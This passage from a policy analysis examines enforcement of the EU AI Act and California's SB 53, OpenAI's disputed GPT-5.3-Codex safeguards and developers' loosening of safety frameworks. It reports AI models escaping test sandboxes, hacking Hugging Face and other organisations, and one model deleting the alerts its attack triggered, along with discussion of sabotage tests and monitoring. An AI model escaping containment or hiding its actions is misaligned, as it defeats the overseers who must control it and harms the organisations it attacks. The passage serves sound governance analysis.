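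### How a company could follow its framework and still break the Act

Suppose a signatory has promised in its framework to hold back only models that could help an expert design a new pathogen, and it releases a model that turns out to be very good at helping novices make a known pathogen. The company has not broken its framework. Under the Act, the AI Office could still argue that the company failed to mitigate a systemic risk, and point to the Code's description of the weapons risk to show that the company should have known about it.

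A framework can also omit a risk. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that providers must address, alongside the four that every signatory has to assess. Under the Code, companies are to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but a company might wrongly conclude that there are none, and its framework would then not protect it.

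Samwald and colleagues wrote that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Following a company's own framework is one step further removed from the Act, so it must be weaker evidence.

A company in this position would still have a decent defence, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements. If the AI Office had held the framework for a year and raised no objection, the company could argue that it reasonably believed its thresholds were good enough. It would have some of the protection of approval even though no official had judged the thresholds. The office can avoid this by objecting early and in writing, which would take no more expertise or staff time than a formal approval step unless the office planned to approve frameworks without reading them carefully.

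The duty in the Act is as vague as New York's repealed ban on "unreasonable" risk, and Hochul's complaint about specificity applies to it too. But Europe added a long document explaining one acceptable way to comply. No court has yet decided how much the Act requires developers to reduce a risk.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier version of its page listed 28, but the eight no longer listed were not major model developers. Most of the other current signatories, such as the translation, software and media firms that use or adapt models, have no model to which the safety chapter would apply, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of the chapter's reach.

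xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign any of the Code. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are not on the list of signatories either.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) notes that the Act also applies to foreign companies that sell their AI in the EU. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta therefore has to persuade officials that its own methods are good enough, without a template they have already endorsed. This is similar to the American rules on mine roofs, except that a mine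 operator had to convince officials before using its own method, while Meta can release a model first and defend it afterwards.

A company might prefer to stay outside the Code because it remains free to choose its methods and the AI Office has no signed commitment to cite against it. But if the office treats the Code as its standard of good practice, as seems likely, a non-signatory will have to explain every important difference between its methods and the Code's.

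### The powers in force since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, so the AI Office had to rely on cooperation. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026.

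Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to compel companies to give it access to their models for evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force eight days later, sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it, even beyond what the company's own employees have. It can order the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators are doing, so that the company can't learn which tests to prepare for. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it must check their links with the company. Neither California's Office of Emergency Services nor New York's DIGIT has any such power.

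The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence suggests that a company has broken the Act. The text of the regulation contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), who argued that the office cannot restrict models and that fines are its strongest power. He more plausibly doubted that a restriction would achieve much if the model remained available online, as it would if its developer had published the weights.

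Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 7% maximum that some accounts give is for a different offence, using AI for a purpose that the Act bans, as the provisions reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya show. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a P2 that could outweigh the cost of delaying a product. A company can also be fined just for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation, so it cannot safely hide a weak risk assessment by declining to discuss it.

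The AI Office needs enough staff to judge what it receives. Forty of its 140 staff members work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is a small team for reading several companies' full model reports and running its own tests, though New York's DIGIT has only begun to hire. The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of independent experts, most of them academics. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert that allows the Commission to use its powers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. This could bring in a capable model that took unusually little computation to train, which SB 53 has no way to do.

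### The first cases

The Commission first used these powers after two disclosures in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before the powers took effect.

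By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies around the world. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission asked, for example, whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. The Code also covers these subjects, so officials can use the replies to compare companies' practice with what signatories have promised.

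OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the rules. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models escaping human control.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report that they could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not opened the proceedings that can lead to a fine, although some headlines describe the companies as under investigation. If it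 opens them and reaches preliminary findings against a company, that company will have at least 21 days to respond.

The Commission also has political reasons to be cautious. Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the US government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

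### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market or in service. Both incidents happened during testing, and OpenAI's involved unreleased models, so several lawyers think the Act does not cover either incident.

One reply is that the Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has broken into another company's systems is operating in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for such cases. But the companies did not set out to test anything in the real world, so a court would have to decide whether "testing in real-world conditions" refers to what a company planned or to what its model did.

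The Commission has also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives some support for this. It explains that a model counts as on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses can be exempt from this rule, but not if the model poses systemic risk. The argument looks strong for a company whose staff use an unreleased model for their daily work, but weaker for a model that the company was only testing, because testing a system is not obviously the same as putting it into service.

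The third reply relies on the duty itself, which covers systemic risks that may stem from "development". That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which seems to rest on this reading. The argument is strongest where the company later released the model, or a closely related one, and had to account for how it was developed. It does not clearly extend to a model that the company never releases.

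Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle the question quickly. He told MLex that the Commission's plan to assess incidents case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover a model that enters the market by its own actions, because the danger arises once the technology exists, not when a company launches it.

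OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which covers the period before a model's release. Each signatory's framework must take account of models the company is developing or using, as well as those it sells, and the company may continue development only if it judges the risks acceptable. But a voluntary code cannot extend the AI Act. If the Act's exemption covers testing before release, the Commission could read these commitments and ask about them, but could not punish a company for breaking them.

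## The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its own safety framework. The Midas Project is a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their published safety commitments. Its accusation was the first of its kind made publicly against a developer, and it depended on one line in a table that OpenAI had written ten months earlier.

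### The release and the accusation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long programming tasks, on 5 February. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it OpenAI's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). A model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the company applied the rating as a precaution. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, so the company could not rule out that it had reached the High level.

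A High rating in cybersecurity calls for several kinds of safeguard. OpenAI had safeguards against misuse by customers, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and checking the identity of people who often use the model's hacking abilities. The Midas Project's accusation concerned safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had these in place before the release, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that its framework did not require them for this model and that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

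### The disputed words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its rules in a table, with a row for each capability threshold and columns for the risk and the safeguards. The row for High cybersecurity capability contains both disputed phrases.

| Text in the row | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards column: "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale | A High rating and heavy use inside the company are enough to trigger the safeguards | The safeguards apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
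| Risk column: "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | Describes a danger and sets no condition | Sets a condition for the safeguards |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a person directing it. According to the risk column, if a model with this ability could also get around OpenAI's restrictions, such as its monitoring, the company might be unable to manage any other risk.

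The framework's wording favours the Midas Project. It puts conditions beside the safeguards they apply to, requiring safeguards against misuse for external deployment and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a further condition, this was the obvious place to say so. OpenAI was using the model internally, and the system card describes monitoring of all internal Codex use that went through its standard tools.

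The purpose of the clause favours OpenAI. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the same row, and the only misalignment risk there involves long-range autonomy. Under the framework, staff should also choose safeguards by first working out how harm could plausibly happen in a given deployment. If a model cannot act alone for long, harm from this misalignment risk is not very plausible.

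But another part of the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims the company can make to show that its protection against a misaligned model is good enough. This suggests that a lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement. OpenAI would then have to support that claim with evidence in a report to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. Under OpenAI's reading, the requirement never applied, so the company did not need the report.

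Long before the dispute, an outside reader, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), concluded in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, but that the framework was unclear about the role of long-range autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity. Stein-Perlman's view seems the fairest, since The Midas Project has the better reading but OpenAI's is not absurd.

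### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI's defence works only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated the ability on these proxies and that internal experts agreed.

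The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model found a key in a log and used it to delete the alerts its attack had set off. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed it still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate benchmark run by the security company Irregular.

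Mowshowitz argues that because OpenAI could not rule out autonomy, it had to treat the model as autonomous. OpenAI had resolved its uncertainty about the cybersecurity rating by treating the model more strictly, but its uncertainty about autonomy led to looser treatment. The framework has no rule on how to resolve doubt about autonomy, so the looser treatment may not be a breach, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds.

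Apollo Research, which tested the model for OpenAI, found that it was better at sabotage than earlier models and warned that this could weaken safety arguments based on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's defence relied on such an argument. Apollo also found that the model rarely acted deceptively, and Apollo's sabotage tests were short exercises in which testers told the model to cause damage. OpenAI may therefore have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex posed little danger of this sort, but it had not done the work needed to show it.

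### Who decides what the rule means

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the final say on whether the framework covers a model in ambiguous cases. It also recommends safeguards, which executives can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI is therefore the first to interpret the rule it wrote. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the Midas Project's account of the case and points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships. Under SB 53, only a court could settle it, and only if the Attorney General sued. In Braithwaite's scheme, an official reviewing the draft framework could have asked whether the safeguards depended on autonomy and required OpenAI to write the answer into it.

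A court would have to decide how much weight to give OpenAI's explanation. The company wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that its "intended meaning" was to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI knows what it meant, and it deserves some credit for stating its reading openly on the day of the release, but it explained the clause only after a model had triggered it. Notes from April 2025 showing the same intention would be much better evidence.

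There are also good reasons not to let the developer's explanation settle the dispute. Outsiders can hold a company to its published text, but not to intentions it never published. In contract law, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer. This reasoning fits a safety framework even better, since the developer drafts all of it.

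Accepting the explanation would also weaken the rule on material modifications. If a developer could loosen its framework by "clarifying" the old text, it would never have to admit or justify the change. OpenAI could have revised the clause before releasing the model, and the Midas Project argues that it should have, even if the rules were unclear. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that the episode was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its plan and change it as needed.

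### What OpenAI said about its compliance

SB 53's good-faith exception applies to misleading statements, so it would not excuse a breach of the framework. It could protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance if they were honest and reasonable. The company's claim that it was confident it had complied would probably qualify, because OpenAI had published its reasoning and a careful reader had found the clause unclear in 2025.

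OpenAI has a weaker defense for the introduction to the system card, where it wrote that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". By Gallagher's count, readers did not learn until page 29 that the company's measures against misalignment might not meet the framework's standard. It would still be difficult to show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, because the fuller account is in the same document.

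OpenAI's own disclosures also provided the best evidence against it. In the system card, the company acknowledges that its monitoring of internal use checked the model's actions only after the fact, and so would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report. Outsiders could hardly have known this otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that the law punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them.

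### Were the company's own rules easier to enforce?

Braithwaite expected companies to write more exact rules than governments do, which would make convictions easier. The dispute partly supports him. Under a general duty to manage risk, outsiders would not have known that a particular rating called for a particular kind of safeguard. The press reported the Midas Project's accusation within five days of the release.

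However, the framework is vague about how good the safeguards must be. It requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and if OpenAI had claimed that its monitoring did so, outsiders would have struggled to prove otherwise. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, studied which actions the framework demands and which it only encourages or allows. OpenAI's handling of this clause gives some support to the conclusion in their title, though that conclusion sounds too harsh for a document that uses the word "require" so often.

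OpenAI also wrote the clause five months before SB 53 became law. A better test of Braithwaite's claim is a set of rules that a company writes knowing that the state can punish it for breaking them.

### What happened to the complaint and the clause

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, it had not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project made its accusation publicly, and it is unclear whether anyone also filed a formal complaint.

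California sued OpenAI in November over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Private groups, which cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, have also used the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It opens with AI agents that escaped human control rather than with companies' violations of their safety frameworks.

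OpenAI had promised to clarify its meaning in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named that as its framework under SB 53. The new document has no equivalent of the disputed clause. Its second cybersecurity tier is worded much like the old High threshold, but OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations rather than any particular safeguard. The document also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI uses in the EU, so the full European text may be more specific.

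OpenAI also kept the Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. In replies Nolan reported in February, the company disputed what the clause meant but did not dispute that it was binding. It could now argue that the clause is voluntary. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face intrusion, but it is unclear whether the rewrite covers this clause.

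### Other accusations

The argument over the clause resumed in July, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face for days without human direction. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, Nolan (2026) quotes Johnston asking where the misalignment safeguards were, now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. Even on OpenAI's own reading, the Preparedness Framework called for them. But by then SB 53 held OpenAI to its Frontier Governance Framework instead, so the company could probably answer that it had no legal duty to provide them.

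Several experts also told Nolan that the models seemed to have crossed the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified stronger safeguards. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, but Johnston conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not be severe enough. A model can also reach it by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The intrusion fits this description better, though OpenAI could dispute whether the target was hardened. The company did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was reviewing the incident.

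In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new framework too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The framework has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and it commits OpenAI to documenting the results of its risk assessments in its model reports. OpenAI promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives the company some discretion.

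The omission matters little for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, whose Critical threshold has almost the same wording as the new third tier. It matters more for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no rating for it from which a reader could work out the tier. OpenAI replied that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices align with regulatory requirements. But the newer document is more than an explanation, because OpenAI designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow.

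Gallagher also accuses other developers. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, its system for hard reasoning problems, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If Google did run the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise, and the remaining complaint is that nobody outside the company could check.

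xAI's case predates SB 53, but its rule was more exact than any of these. In August 2025 xAI published a promise not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The number left no room for argument, so xAI disputed which models the rule covered.

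## Changes developers made to their published frameworks

OpenAI and xAI answered their critics by arguing about what their rules meant. A developer can also escape a rule by rewriting it, and several have done so since 2025. In the most important case, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 with a version without the promise to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models.

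### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. ASL-2 was the standard for ordinary models. ASL-3, which the company activated in May 2025, adds stronger protection against the use of a model to make weapons and the theft of its weights. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the ASL a model required.

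Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 described what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. It would try quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would pause training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

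Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research group, point out that the 2023 version of this exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, but from 2024 an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards was enough.

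Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | May 2025 (version 2.2) | February 2026 (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | Describe the risk in a public report and explain why the benefits justify it |
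| Competitors have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic commits to the strongest safeguards only if competitors have them or it has a clear lead |
| Protecting weights from state-backed hackers | Required at higher capability thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| First threshold for AI that does AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | A model that can compress two years of AI progress into one |
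| Outsiders' role in risk assessment | Experts give input | Experts publish a review, but only for the most capable models and only if the public report leaves out important information |

Anthropic's revision loosened its promises about more capable models, but the company kept its ASL-3 safeguards for existing models and promised to maintain them whatever other companies do.

Williams and Freund say the main change is in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so first or if it is well ahead. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in those two situations, but only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence that they apply. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell, so the promise to delay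 will rarely bind it.

The new threshold for AI research also came at a convenient time for Anthropic. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic replaced the threshold two weeks later. It had already done much of this work in a published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but its framework no longer required it to.

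### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic published its reasons on the same day. In the new policy, it described a collective action problem, in which a careful company that pauses alone falls behind and the least careful companies set the pace. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old policy had become hard to sustain.

Capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that it was high. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and a company might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable states was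 "currently not possible".

The company considered keeping its promise but defining the higher safety levels to make them easy to meet. It rejected this option because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. This was the more honest choice, because a promise to pause unless safeguards are "appropriate" would have sounded much like the old one but allowed the company to release almost any model.

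Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a longer defence in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He thinks the old policy worked where its targets were ambitious but achievable. Making models hard to trick into helping with weapons required many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and he doubts they would have managed it without the policy. But he saw no way to protect model weights from state-backed hackers within about two years, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by slowing it just as much. He did not think Anthropic should do either alone.

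He also argued that the promise to pause distorted the company's judgement. If crossing a threshold would stop development, staff are under pressure to conclude that a model has not crossed it. This concern is serious because the same people run the tests and bear the consequences, but it could also be an argument for having someone else run the tests.

### What the critics objected to

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but he still holds that it broke them. He thinks the policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also expects Anthropic to use its competitors' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead with almost any model.

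Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company's safety policy bound them in advance. Mowshowitz reproduces an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger now says that the text did draw clear lines, but that he never claimed Anthropic would not move them. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or of who had made important decisions because of those promises.

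Both sides are partly right. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but people outside the company took it as a promise, and some Anthropic staff encouraged them to. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he argues that the company should not have published it and should now answer for breaking it.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that it was better to say so than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They also valued its new Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months and cover the riskiest models that only its own staff use. Still, they worried that a company that admits to unacceptable risk in a report will face much less pressure than one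 that breaks a promise to pause, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to loosen their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They hoped others would copy the Risk Reports.

### Other revisions since 2025

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold to its policy for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May that the company may have abandoned this promise, one of its earliest. That same month, around the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic loosened ASL-3 so that it no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could manage such a theft and that the greater danger came from many users getting round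 a model's safeguards.

Anthropic's first update after the February 2026 rewrite, on 2 April, mostly made clarifications, including that the company remained free to pause if it saw fit. On 29 April it tightened its oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, explaining in its log that the change was to "better track the threat model of concern", which could describe a stricter or a looser threshold.

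OpenAI's April 2025 revision both loosened and tightened its framework. The Decoder reported that the company could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided overall risk did not increase. In exchange, OpenAI would publish reports on how well its safeguards worked. The separate framework it wrote for SB 53 in May 2026 was looser on at least one point, because it left out the disputed clause on misalignment safeguards.

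In August 2026, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its safety practices. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company would rewrite its Preparedness Framework and that its most capable training runs now required a new kind of monitoring that adds about 20% to the computation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI described these changes as part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the attack.

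The pause matters because OpenAI had promised one if a model reached its Critical threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company judged in August that its unreleased Astra model presented a Critical risk in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. So a voluntary promise to pause can have some effect, contrary to what Karnofsky expected. But the pause was short, and OpenAI alone decided what it covered and when the company had done enough.

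Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025 by adding a capability threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. By July 2026, however, the Future of Life Institute had criticised Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The criticism appeared in the latest edition of the institute's AI Safety Index, which assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year.

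xAI was not among the four, but its one clear numerical limit had already lost much of its force in August 2025, when the company decided that it did not apply to a coding model. A developer can loosen a rule this way without changing a word, and a comparison of published versions would miss it.

The index supports Zhu's finding that most changes to developers' frameworks weakened them. Both rely on judgement about what counts as weaker, and the institute campaigns for stricter regulation. But the two used different methods and reached similar conclusions, so the frameworks probably did become weaker. METR's comparisons are less useful here because they show what frameworks contained at a given time rather than how they changed.

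### Does legal force make developers promise less?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to make those promises vaguer or remove them, because precise promises are easier to break. Companies feel some of this pressure even without a law. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. It had also not designed one set of tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy specified. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a general requirement. It had sensible reasons, since the short interval rushed the testers and the science could not support such an exact margin, but both changes also loosened precise rules that the company had broken.

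Much of the loosening also came before California passed SB 53 in September 2025, including Anthropic's revisions of March and May and OpenAI's of April. Companies might have been preparing for regulation, since the EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024, but fear of a Californian penalty cannot explain these revisions.

SB 53 probably gave Anthropic little legal reason to remove the promise to pause when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect. The law enforced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic had published in December 2025 while declaring that the older policy would remain voluntary. Breaking the promise would therefore probably not have violated SB 53. The company could still have worried about the ban on misleading statements, which covers what a developer tells the public about managing catastrophic risk in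 any document.

In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not abandon their commitments "quietly". Anthropic published its reasons for abandoning this commitment the same day, although SB 53 allows 30 days for a material modification. The law requires developers to explain such changes, but this does not stop developers from making them.

Competition is a better explanation of the rewrite, and it is the one Anthropic gave. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company has an interest in blaming its competitors, but others in the industry describe the same pressure. After OpenAI's pause, a Google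 DeepMind employee said that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily, according to The Next Web.

Making frameworks legally binding has probably had a different effect, leading companies to split them in two. Anthropic and OpenAI each now have one document for regulators and another that they call voluntary or that goes beyond the law. A company can put its more ambitious promises in the second document, where breaking them carries no statutory penalty. The clause missing from OpenAI's legal document is the best evidence that the legal document is also the vaguer one. But this is only one clause, and the document might be vague partly because it also serves as a public summary for the EU.

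The law may also keep developers from dropping some risks from their frameworks, though it does not control how much they promise to do about each one. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic's new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework does cover them, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, which is further evidence that developers are not simply retreating from regulation. A law that binds every competitor puts a company at less of a disadvantage than a promise that binds only itself, so a company can loosen its own rules and sincerely support stricter ones for everybody.

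### How approval could separate good revisions from bad ones

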